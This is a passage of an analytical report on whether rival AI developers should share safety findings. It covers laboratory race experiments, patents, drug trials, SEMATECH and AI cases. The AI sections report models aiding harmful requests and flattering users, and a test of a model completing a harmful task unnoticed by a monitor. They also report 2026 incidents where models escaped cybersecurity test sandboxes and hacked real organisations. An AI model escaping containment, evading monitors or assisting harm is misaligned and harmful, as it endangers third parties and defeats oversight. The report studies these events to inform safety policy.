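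The copying fits the models of Fudenberg and Koh, in which a company that can see its rival slow down may slow down too. Those models depend on this response, but a tendency to copy the last move is much weaker than a firm policy of stopping whenever the rival stops.

### What people do when they are ahead, behind or level

In the one-shot race models, seeing a rival's capability is most dangerous when the two developers are closely matched. Patent-race experiments provide related evidence, but only about how hard people compete, not how careful they are.

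Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had pairs of players race to a fixed level of knowledge for a prize. In each round, each player chose whether to pay for no research, a little or a lot, knowing both players' positions. If both did some research, each gained an extra point of knowledge from the other. Players invested most when they were level, less when they led and least when they were behind. They also invested more after a round in which they had learned from each other, which is evidence against the idea that spillover always weakens the incentive to do research. This finding is harder to interpret, because only pairs in which both players were already investing could learn from each other.

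Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, had found only limited support for the theory. In his experiment, leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the gap between competitors mostly did not have the predicted effect. Level competitors invested more near the end of the race, but so did people who had made progress in general.

The findings about laggards seem to conflict. In the AI race experiment, people who were behind were, if anything, more willing to take risks, while in Kassab and Xie's experiment they held back. The different rules may explain much of this. A player losing a patent race has to pay for every further attempt and will probably get nothing for it, whereas a player losing the AI race earned more in every round by choosing Unsafe and faced a setback only if they caught up. An AI developer that has fallen behind shares something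 with both players, because catching up is very expensive but skipping tests saves money. Learning of a rival's lead could therefore make it spend less and also take less care.

Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment, published by Silipo in 2005, in which competitors could choose to do their research together. Pairs who started even were more likely to cooperate than unequal pairs, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish. This fits the models of Fudenberg and Koh, in which competitors' restraint depends on their expecting further rounds.

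### How far the participants can stand in for companies

| Experiment | Participants | What competitors could see | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemus and Marshall | Students at one university | Scores, in half the contests | Whether there was a leaderboard |
| Boudreau and Lakhani | Professional and student programmers | Scores, and in some groups working code | When code became visible, and how the prize was split |
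| Fernández Domingos and Han | Paid online participants | Moves, earnings, risk and progress | The maximum risk of a setback |
| Kassab and Xie | Pairs in a laboratory | Complete information | Starting positions and length of the race |

The programmers are the participants most like AI developers' staff, and some of their behavior probably depended more on the work than on who paid for it. Anyone who can read a better program has less reason to repeat its author's mistakes. The reduction in duplicated work and the convergence on a few approaches are therefore the results most likely to carry over to companies. The fall in participation is less likely to carry over, because frontier developers have already committed themselves. People who signed up for TopCoder lost nothing by staying away, so more than four fifths of them in each group never submitted anything.

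The results from the online participants are harder to interpret. They received £2 for about 20 minutes plus a bonus of up to £5, so a setback cost them only a few pounds. People may take risks with such a sum that they would never take with a company, or they may be less tempted to take risks than an executive for whom winning is worth billions. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that real races involve many competitors, regulation and concern for reputation, and that their own race was short. Companies also deal with each other for years, which gives them more chance to reward restraint than two strangers have in nine rounds. But a board or an investor may press a company to match a rival even when its researchers would rather wait.

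Another difference is that a setback in the game hurt only the winner, so players had no reason to care about their rival's safety except that a careful rival was easier to beat. AI developers would have another reason to care if an accident at one of them harmed the others.

The participants in these contests and games never decided what to disclose. The organisers set the rule, and the computer reported the facts accurately. The results therefore apply best to an arrangement in which an outside evaluator measures every developer in the same way and publishes the findings, and less well to voluntary sharing.

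The AI race game could be adapted to test the effect of information. Researchers could randomly assign pairs to see each other's progress, whether the rival had chosen Safe, both, or neither. The one-shot models suggest that seeing progress would make closely matched players less careful, at least when a slight lead greatly improves the chance of winning. The models of Fudenberg and Koh suggest that seeing whether the rival chose Safe would help both players hold back, provided they expected enough further rounds. To test the second prediction properly, researchers would also have to make accidents harm both players, because a player who can't be hurt by a rival's recklessness has little reason to reward its restraint.

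## Evidence from other industries that had to disclose or chose to pool findings

Outside the laboratory, economists have to find an event that changed what companies knew about one another's research, then compare the firms or inventions it affected with similar ones it didn't. They have done this with a law that made inventors publish sooner, news of rivals' failed drugs, and a research pool that competing chip makers set up.

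### A law that published methods sooner

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and in return the inventor has to explain how it works. The US patent office used to publish the explanation only when it granted the patent, which in 2000 took about three and a half years on average. Rejected and withdrawn applications stayed secret. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the rule, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

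Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that the Act brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. They compared US patents with their European "twins", patents on the same inventions. The European Patent Office had published applications after 18 months since it opened in 1977. Growing interest in an invention should affect both twins, so a change in the US patent alone points to the new rule. The details below come from the working paper, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), which covers 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003.

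After the Act, the US twins received 14.7 per cent more citations from later patents in the ten years following publication. Overlap fell between the most similar US patents and rose between distantly related ones, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. The three economists conclude that inventors duplicated less of one another's work and built on more of it. US patents also received their first few citations 25 to 29 per cent sooner after the application date, but part of that gain is automatic, because nobody can cite a document that is secret.

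The twins had already been published in Europe, so the comparison can detect an effect only if inventors pay more attention to what the US office publishes, which they apparently do. The effects were larger with Japanese twins, which are harder for Americans to read. The estimates may therefore understate the effect of making a method public for the first time.

Research budgets don't have twins as patents do, so measuring the effect on spending required comparing companies. Companies in fields where patents had taken longest to grant saw the largest change in how soon their applications became public. Among publicly listed firms, those whose applications came out about 16 months sooner than other firms' (one standard deviation of exposure) raised their research spending by 4 per cent. Hegde and colleagues compare this to raising the US research tax credit by 6 to 16 percentage points.

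This estimate is less certain than the one for citations. Companies in slow fields may have had other reasons to spend more after 2000, and the working paper's introduction says only that publication "possibly increases R&D". Some legal scholars also doubt that people learn much from patent documents, though surveys of inventors suggest otherwise. Still, it seems safe to say that the drop in research opponents predicted did not occur.

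That differs from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's spillover model, in which firms do less research when more of it reaches their rivals. The likely reason is that the law made methods public without letting rivals use them freely. Under the Act, owners could stop imitators once a patent was granted and claim royalties for use between publication and grant. Applicants who preferred secrecy could keep an application hidden until grant if they gave up patent protection abroad. Publication affected citations most in the fields where applicants chose this option most often. So rivals seem to learn most from disclosure in fields where companies guard their methods most closely. Owners in those fields also have the most to lose if nothing prevents copying.

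### Learning that a rival's drug has failed

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase II is the first serious test of whether it works, and only about 16 per cent of the drugs that enter it reach the market. When a company abandons a drug, its competitors usually find out quickly from a press release, a financial report or an updated list of projects. They may see an opening in the market or a warning about their own drug.

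Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured which reaction is stronger. He followed about 10,600 phase II projects (each one drug for one disease) between 1997 and 2014. He compared how often companies abandoned a project in the two quarters after a rival's failure with how often companies that had received no such news abandoned projects for the same disease at the same stage. He sorted the failures by whether the rival's drug was for the same disease and whether it had the same mechanism, meaning it acted on the same biological target in the same way.

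| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate of abandonment | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | +109% | +72% to +155% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% | +5% to +31% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | −5% | −14% to +5% |

(The ranges follow from the standard errors that Krieger reports.)

On average, companies treated a rival's failure as technical information. They took the failure as a warning if the rival's drug worked in the same way as theirs, and the warning was strongest when the drugs also targeted the same disease. The failure of a competing drug with a different mechanism made no clear difference.

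In 2018 the drug company Incyte announced that epacadostat, its cancer drug that blocks an enzyme, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a skin cancer trial of its own drug against the same enzyme, citing epacadostat's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of a similar drug, which it had gained by buying another company for $1.25 billion.

Similar drugs may fail for similar reasons, so two companies could each get bad results of their own within a few months without learning anything from each other. Krieger checked this by looking only at projects too young to have finished a typical trial, and by leaving out projects that were close to the end of their own trials. The results hardly changed. Abandonments also did not rise before the rival's announcement, though they probably would have if both companies were discovering the same problem independently.

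The percentages are large partly because companies rarely abandon projects. In an average quarter, they officially drop 1.2 per cent of these projects. Doubling that rate for half a year still leaves about 95 projects in 100 running. Krieger roughly estimates that without learning from rivals, companies would have kept projects going for 1,683 more quarters in total, an increase of 3.7 per cent. He estimates that this learning redirected more than $2 billion. Akcigit and Liu's model gave a much larger saving, 23 per cent per successful drug, but it assumes that one firm's dead end is always a dead end for the other. In practice, companies often learn that a rival's drug failed without learning why, and they have some reason to think theirs is different.

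News of failure doesn't necessarily reduce total investment either. A company that expects to learn from its rivals' trials can take on a riskier project, because it will have more chances to quit early. Krieger found some sign of this in phase II, where projects with more rivals using the same mechanism were abandoned at a rate about 24 per cent higher throughout the phase, as if companies had let weaker candidates into it. He warns that this kind of learning can also draw companies into the same few lines of research, much as the TopCoder contestants converged on a few programs when they could read each other's code.

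Two of his smaller findings matter for AI. In markets with few competitors, companies became more likely to continue their own projects when a rival with a different mechanism failed, because each exit leaves more of the market to the remaining companies. Companies in phase III, which had more evidence of their own, did not react to phase II failures. An AI developer that learns a rival has abandoned a model may therefore continue with its own if it uses a different approach or trusts its own tests more.

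### Failures of safety

Many drugs fail because they are unsafe, and how much a rival can learn from a failure depends on its cause. Krieger cites a study of AstraZeneca's projects in which about half the safety failures came from the drug's main biological target and the other half from its effects elsewhere in the body. A problem with the target is relevant to every company developing drugs for it, while a side effect elsewhere may be peculiar to one compound. An AI developer that reports a failed safeguard could likewise say whether the weakness lies in a training method that its rivals also use or in a filter that only it has built.

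Publicizing a software security flaw can make it more dangerous, which isn't true of a drug's side effects. If the person who finds the flaw tells only the software's maker, the maker can fix it before attackers hear of it, but has little reason to hurry. If the finder tells everyone, customers can protect themselves and press the maker to fix it, but attackers can use the flaw until then. A common compromise is to tell the maker first and set a date for publication.

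A prompt that defeats one AI company's safeguards will sometimes defeat another's, so competitors also need time to fix their models before the public learns of it. This is a good reason to share such findings within a closed group first. It applies less to findings that outsiders can't exploit, such as evidence that a model behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

### A research pool among competing chip makers

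Fourteen US chip companies formed a research consortium called SEMATECH in 1987, after losing much of the world market to Japanese producers. It worked on manufacturing technology and did not design or sell chips. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the US Department of Defense paid almost half. Each member owed 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and could spend as much as it liked on its own research.

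*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes two ways such a pool could affect research spending. Some research benefits competitors so much that each company would rather leave it to someone else. If SEMATECH overcame this free riding by making every member pay, members' total research spending should have risen by up to 1 per cent of sales. If it instead spared them from doing the same work 14 times, their total spending should have fallen.

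Irwin and Klenow compared Sematech members with other chip companies before and after 1988, using data on 71 companies, including 6 of the 14 members. After controlling for company age, earlier spending and lasting differences between companies, they found that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales. For 1991 this came to about $300 million, or 9 per cent of the research spending in their sample.

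Members' average research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales, while other companies' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. The $300 million is therefore an estimate of how much more members would have spent if their spending had grown like that of the other companies. It could be wrong if the companies that joined would have spent differently from the others even without joining.

A $300 million reduction is also large for a pool of this size. The six members in the data paid at most $90 million a year in dues. For their total spending to fall by $300 million, they must have dropped $300–390 million of their own work, or $50–65 million each. Each member's cut would then equal a quarter to a third of SEMATECH's whole budget. This is possible if each company would otherwise have done much of the same research. But by 1991 more than half the budget went to projects with equipment suppliers,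 and it is less clear how much of that work the members would have done themselves.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the data and could not reproduce many of the published results. Two sets of columns in the main table were swapped. One estimate, published as a fall of about 1 percentage point, should have been about 0.01, which is effectively zero. That estimate weighted all companies equally, and giving large companies more weight still produced a fall of 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make or design chips or similar devices, so they were a poor comparison group.

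Flamm and Wang then dropped the unsuitable companies, added 46 others and extended the period to 1998. Even with these changes, the margins of error remained large, and the results varied with the method and the choice of companies. They conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending "somewhat". That conclusion is reasonable, and the $300 million figure should not be given much weight.

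Even a reliable fall in research spending would not show whether members had cut out duplicated work or were leaving research to others. To tell, we would need to know whether their technology improved as fast as before. Irwin and Klenow looked at output per worker, but it varied too much for them to draw a conclusion. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 per cent of sales relative to other companies', but that is several times the estimated saving on research, so most of the rise must have had another cause.

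The rules did make one kind of free riding difficult, because a member could not stay in SEMATECH and pay less than its dues. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 members how SEMATECH had affected their research budgets, and five replied. Two said it had let them spend less by making research more efficient, and three said it had made no difference. This is very little evidence, but it fits reduced duplication slightly better than free riding.

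A pool can also increase research by making new projects worthwhile, as Flamm and Wang point out. To use invented numbers, suppose two companies each need the same $30 million of preparatory work, and each would then spend $20 million on its own product, which would earn $45 million. Alone, each would spend $50 million to earn $45 million, so neither starts. If they split the preparatory work, each spends $35 million and makes a profit, and total research rises from nothing to $70 million. Savings from a pool may also attract new companies, whose research adds to the total.

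After the government subsidy ended in 1996, SEMATECH's members kept paying and contributed more than before, so they evidently found it useful. This doesn't show how SEMATECH affected investment, since companies may value a pool because it lets them spend less. Three members had left by early 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had shifted from developing chip-making processes to giving grants to equipment companies.

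The way knowledge spread through SEMATECH is more instructive for AI than the spending figures. More than half of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, for between 6 and 30 months. In a government survey, several executives said that technology spread most easily through personal contact. Irwin and Klenow report in *Sematech* (1996) that, in chip production generally, most production knowledge stays inside the company that gains it, though a significant fraction reaches others. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange findings but do not run a joint laboratory. If AI knowledge spreads as chip-making knowledge does, written exchanges will pass on only part of it.

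### What differs in AI development

Thousands of companies file patents, and many develop drugs, but only a handful train frontier models. SEMATECH is the closest match in numbers, but its 14 members had a common foreign rival, which gave them a reason to cooperate that AI developers may not share. In a small group, it is easier to notice who is contributing nothing, and each company gains more when a competitor drops out. Krieger's finding about uncrowded markets is therefore a better guide to frontier AI than his average result. It suggests that news of a rival's pause could encourage others to continue unless they think the reason for the pause threatens their own models.

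Copying is much faster in software. A phase II trial lasts about two and a half years, and a patent application becomes public after 18 months. In 18 months, a frontier developer has usually replaced its model more than once. Inventors could accept the patent rule partly because it left them a long head start. An AI developer that published its training methods immediately would keep very little of its head start, although rivals would still need the computing power to use those methods. An 18-month delay would harm the developer much less, but by then rivals might have little left to learn.

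The protection that came with disclosure is least likely to carry over to AI. Patent owners could publish and still exclude imitators, and drug companies also have strong patents. AI developers protect their training methods mainly by keeping them secret, and a rival can use a published technique inside its own data centre without anyone outside knowing. We therefore can't use the 4 per cent rise in research spending to predict what would happen if AI developers had to reveal methods without getting an enforceable right in return. Spending would be at least as likely to fall, as it does in the spillover model. The fall in duplicated work should carry over better, as with the TopCoder contest.

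Companies in these industries also didn't face the risk of a shared disaster. A chip maker lost nothing when a competitor's factory performed badly, and a failed drug mostly harmed the company that developed it and the patients who took it. If an accident at one AI developer would hurt the others too, they have a reason to share safety findings that chip makers didn't have for sharing a better production process. That reason is weaker for a company that expects only its rival to be blamed.

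## What followed when AI developers shared safety findings

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged warnings in private, and several companies have admitted that their own tests had gone wrong. Judging whether any of this improved safety requires knowing whether a company changed something afterwards, whether the shared finding was the reason, and whether the company would have made the change anyway. The companies usually describe their changes in some detail but seldom say what prompted them.

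### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. They published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's tests of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and two models that answer directly, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can do either. Both companies ran the same tests on their own models for comparison.

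The testers used the same programming interface as paying customers, so they could have run many of these tests without an agreement. But under the agreement, each company relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have blocked the tests. The companies also showed each other their results before publication, to avoid serious misunderstandings.

Anthropic's most labor-intensive test used one AI model to examine another. A version of Claude Opus 4 trained to help with any request played the user and invented situations, starting from 250 short instructions. In one situation, a financial firm wanted to sell risky investments to a retired widow. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, almost always with no indication of which model it was assessing. The scores for misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

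GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks, if their background instructions encouraged it. A direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it often helped less fully and had to be given more elaborate excuses. Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious. Bowman and colleagues also found that every model except o3 had problems with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, all six models, including o3, at times encouraged beliefs that appeared to be delusions, though Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most.

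OpenAI's tests covered different ground:

| What the model had to do | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a password in its instructions secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores | A test that all three pass can't rank them |
| Obey its background instructions when a user contradicts them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 | Testers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models |
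| Resist 60 harmful questions, each disguised in about 20 ways | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | Most of the gap came from scoring errors |
| Answer factual questions from memory | The Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the time; o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones | In normal use, the models can look facts up |
| Avoid deception in 13 staged tasks, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the companies | Testers designed almost all the tasks to defeat OpenAI's smaller reasoning models |

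How a model's results on the factual questions are judged can depend heavily on what the tester values. Suppose one model answers 30 out of 100 questions and another answers all 100, and each gets half of its answers right. The first makes 15 errors and the second makes 50, but the second also gives 35 more correct answers. On one of OpenAI's two sets of questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. OpenAI recommended that Anthropic pay attention to Claude's refusals. Anthropic in turn found in its own tests that o3 refused harmless requests more often than any other model, in about 4 per cent of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

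### Why a company's tests can mislead about a rival's model

A company develops its tests alongside its models and tends to fix the failures those tests reveal, so its models may do well on its own tests without being safer in general. The testing software can also give the company's models an advantage. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a set-up built for Claude, where they had to write tool commands as plain text instead of using OpenAI's usual mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6 per cent of conversations.

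Automatic scoring misjudged some answers in OpenAI's tests. In one test, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without breaking the law. The scoring program passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Claude Opus 4, which told the landlord to apply the same lawful criteria to everyone. OpenAI found such errors for every model, but more often for the two Claude models.

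Tests can also be unfair to the company that wrote them. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 10 of 100 prompts, mostly different ones. If testers keep only the 10 prompts that the first model failed, it will fail all of them, while the second may fail just one. OpenAI built its test of conflicting instructions in much this way, so it expected the Claude models to do well. Anthropic likewise wrote some of its scenarios with Claude's known weaknesses in mind.

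A poor fit between a model and a test can even make the model look safer, because a model that struggles to use its tools can't do much damage with them. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model tried to complete a harmful task without a second model noticing. The Claude models succeeded more often than the others, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own software, which discarded the other models' private reasoning between turns.

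Both companies therefore warned against precise comparisons. The results are better evidence that a model can behave badly than of how often it would do so in normal use. In Anthropic's main test, o3 was at least as resistant to misuse as the Claude models, but it was less resistant in a second test, where the AI examiner chose its own lines of attack. Competitors in the race models act on exact knowledge of each other, but a developer that treated these scores as exact could easily have misjudged how its safeguards compared with its rival's.

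### What the two companies changed

The exercise probably improved the tests. Anthropic reports that testing OpenAI's models helped it refine its tools and find many ways to improve its evaluations. OpenAI re-examined some of its tests and concluded that shared software and standards would make a future exercise easier. These claims are believable because some faults in a test appear only when someone runs it on an unfamiliar model, though an outside evaluator might have found the same faults.

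The evidence that the exercise changed the models is weaker. OpenAI said GPT-5 had made progress on sycophancy, false statements and misuse, but it released the model in early August, only about a month after the testing ended. It also said the weaknesses Anthropic found broadly matched its existing research priorities. So OpenAI would probably have made most of these improvements anyway.

Anthropic reported that its next model, Opus 4.1, was significantly better on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy. Anthropic had also changed its models' background instructions to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI's four groups of tests did not include sycophancy, so its results are unlikely to explain that improvement. A change aimed at something OpenAI had specifically criticized, such as Claude's unnecessary refusals, would have been stronger evidence that the shared findings had an effect.

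Anthropic and OpenAI published their results during a dispute. Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report based on one by Engadget. The testing was over by then, so we can't tell whether the companies would have started it during the dispute.

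Anthropic expected exercises like this to remain a small part of its safety work, because they take a lot of organizing and require skill with unfamiliar models. It preferred to publish its tests for anyone to use, and had already begun to do so. Sharing published tests with more developers takes little extra work, but developers can also train their models to pass them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange

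The agreement that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 is meant to be permanent rather than a single exercise. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* names three kinds of information that it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) or ways to corrupt its training data;
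- threats, such as information about people who may try to break into a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act without human direction.

Sharing is voluntary, and the information goes only to members. The Forum had already tried the idea on a small scale by helping notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats.

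A competitor learns much more about a model's strength from a warning about a capability of concern than from a warning about a jailbreak, so this part of the agreement comes closest to sharing the knowledge that raises the risk in the one-shot race models. Nearly a year later, the Frontier Model Forum said in its *Progress Update* that members had shared the information covered by the agreement. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They included no capability finding, so it is unclear how much members have told one another about what their most dangerous models can do.

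The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance, with accompanying test data, on how models should answer requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, for example in biology or computer security. This is the most specific product of the exchange that the Forum describes. If every member would otherwise have written its own guidance, the exchange saved them some duplicated work, as SEMATECH may have done for chip makers.

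The Forum says the information supported its members' efforts to make their models safer. This may well be true, because a company that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model the same day and might find a fault it hadn't known about. But the text of the agreement and the results of the exchange are not public, so outsiders don't know how many jailbreaks members have shared, how many worked on another member's model, or how long the repairs took. They have to rely on the account of the companies, which would like to show that voluntary cooperation works.

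The Forum could publish these figures without revealing any of the jailbreaks. It would also help to know how many shared jailbreaks the recipient had already found, since that would show how much would have happened without sharing. Counts for each member would be more sensitive but would reveal the free riding that Gordon and colleagues' security model predicts. A voluntary agreement doesn't prevent free riding, though with only six members, the others would probably notice it.

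The Forum planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership. A wider exchange would protect more people, because an attacker can use a known jailbreak against a company that was never warned about it. It would also create more opportunities for a leak.

### A disclosure that led a rival to search its records

The best evidence that one developer's disclosure changed another's behavior comes from the accidents of July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been testing how well their models could break into computer systems. The models were supposed to attack only fictional targets, but some reached real ones.

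| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announces a break-in without naming OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models did it after escaping from a test |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own test records and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic finishes identifying three incidents, each affecting a different organisation |
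| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the organisations and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |

The first date comes from Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* and the rest from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic states that it began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The timing supports this, since the review began two days after the disclosure. Such a statement needs some support because companies like to appear responsible. Anthropic also had to admit that it had overlooked the problem for months. The earliest incidents dated from April, and until the review neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were connected to the internet.

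Anthropic might never have found the incidents without a reason to look. Only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed were involved, and the two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. OpenAI's disclosure almost certainly led Anthropic to find the problem sooner, and so to stop the tests before they could do more harm, although better monitoring might have caught it eventually.

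The disclosure worked even though the two accidents had different causes. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a closed test environment. Anthropic's models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left one open, and the models used it. Anthropic therefore needed to know only that a model under test might reach the internet, not the technical details of OpenAI's accident. Knowing this gives a rival very little help in building a stronger model.

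After the review, Anthropic promised to monitor its test records continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check outside testing companies more strictly. These measures address what it found in its own records, so OpenAI's disclosure was only an indirect cause. *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing* (Gold, 2026) reported that both companies had stopped their cybersecurity tests. Stopping them reduced the immediate danger, but it also temporarily reduced how much the companies learned about what their models could do.

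OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose private exchange seems suited to a warning of this kind. Yet Anthropic credits OpenAI's public disclosure and mentions no private warning. There may have been one, but by Anthropic's account the public disclosure was enough. The case is strong evidence that a disclosure can help a rival. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI's choice to disclose was not entirely free, and the case is weak evidence that a developer will disclose an accident nobody else knows about.

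Anthropic's disclosure is a better example of that, since the organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Why it published is less clear than why it searched. Straight Arrow News reported that some security experts suggested the publicity around OpenAI's announcement had given Anthropic an opening to discuss its own mistakes. Anthropic may also have hoped to influence the US government's voluntary framework on advanced AI, which had a deadline days away, or may simply have thought that the affected organisations and the public should know.

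### Meta and a shared testing company

On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had also hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta, like Anthropic, had used Irregular. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed Irregular for a configuration error that gave the model internet access.

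It is much harder to say what led to this disclosure. Fortune (2026) credits The Information with reporting the incident before Meta confirmed it, though Fortune's dates don't quite match those from Reuters. Mann's report for The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed people who knew about the incident. If that report came first, Meta may have spoken only because the news was already out. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

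Anthropic had searched its own records and urged other developers to do the same, and Meta may have followed that advice. Irregular, which was investigating after Anthropic's findings, may also have told Meta about the problem. Or Meta may have found the incident by itself before either company said anything.

The incidents at Anthropic and Meta show that relying on the same evaluator can expose several developers to the same mistake. But a shared evaluator can also pass a warning from one developer to the others faster than they would warn each other.

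### How often developers visibly respond to outside findings

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic decided to use outside evaluators more after the incidents. Anthropic also began talks with METR about an independent review in which METR would see all the records. An evaluator that examines several companies avoids some of the problems of the 2025 exercise, because it has no model of its own to favor.

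Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). METR left out some supporting details, and readers could not always tell where, so a competitor would have learned less from the report than METR learned from the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessment in 2026, the first in February and March and the second from August to October.

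The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, examines whether developers act on outside findings. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard by the developers' own published standards. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

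For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response in 154 cases, or 86 per cent. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

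Developers may have acted on some of the findings counted in the 86 per cent figure. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, to avoid embarrassment or helping attackers, or it may announce the fix without saying who found the problem. OpenAI's progress on misuse in GPT-5 would not count as a response to Anthropic's tests under the study's definition, because OpenAI did not attribute it to them. Anthropic's review in July 2026 would meet the attribution requirement, since Anthropic named the disclosure that prompted it.

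The other 14 per cent may also overstate influence. A company can credit an outside finding for a change it had already planned, perhaps to show that it listens. To check, researchers would need to know what the company was working on before it received the finding, and only the company or an evaluator with access to its records could tell them.

The study is also limited to developers' responses to findings about their own models. Competitors have less obligation to react and can more easily keep quiet, so a similar count for them would probably show even fewer visible responses. Anthropic's search of its records would be one of the exceptions. The search took little work compared with changing a model, and the possible harm was serious and easy to recognize. Developers may be slower to act on a rival's finding if they would have to retrain a model or delay a release.

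A developer may have a good reason not to act on a finding. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are a useful guide to a model outside the test settings. The testers in the 2025 exercise would not have wanted anyone to take several of their results literally. A count of public responses doesn't show whether a company studied a finding and rejected it or never read it. Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, making repairs and checking those repairs. If developers had to answer every serious finding in writing, competitors could also see which warnings each developer, which knows its own model best, had taken seriously.

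## How rivals' capability news has moved releases, pauses and safety rules

Outsiders can see what an AI company does after a competitor publishes a strong capability result. This is the nearest observable case to developers deliberately sharing such results with one another, because outsiders can't see what follows when they do so in private.

A published result usually comes with a product, so competitors lose customers at the same time as they learn something. The company publishing it chooses the date and the scores, and gets nothing in return. In a private exchange, two companies could tell each other about models months before release, including models that had disappointed them. A company that hurries after a rival's launch may be responding to lost sales more than to information, so sharing a test score privately would probably speed up releases less than a public launch does. But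 a private warning would leave a competitor more time to change its plans.

### DeepSeek's R1

In the week of 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). Shares in some technology and energy companies fell. In a post on 27 January, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised R1, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and welcomed the new competitor. He also wrote "we will pull up some releases", according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025).

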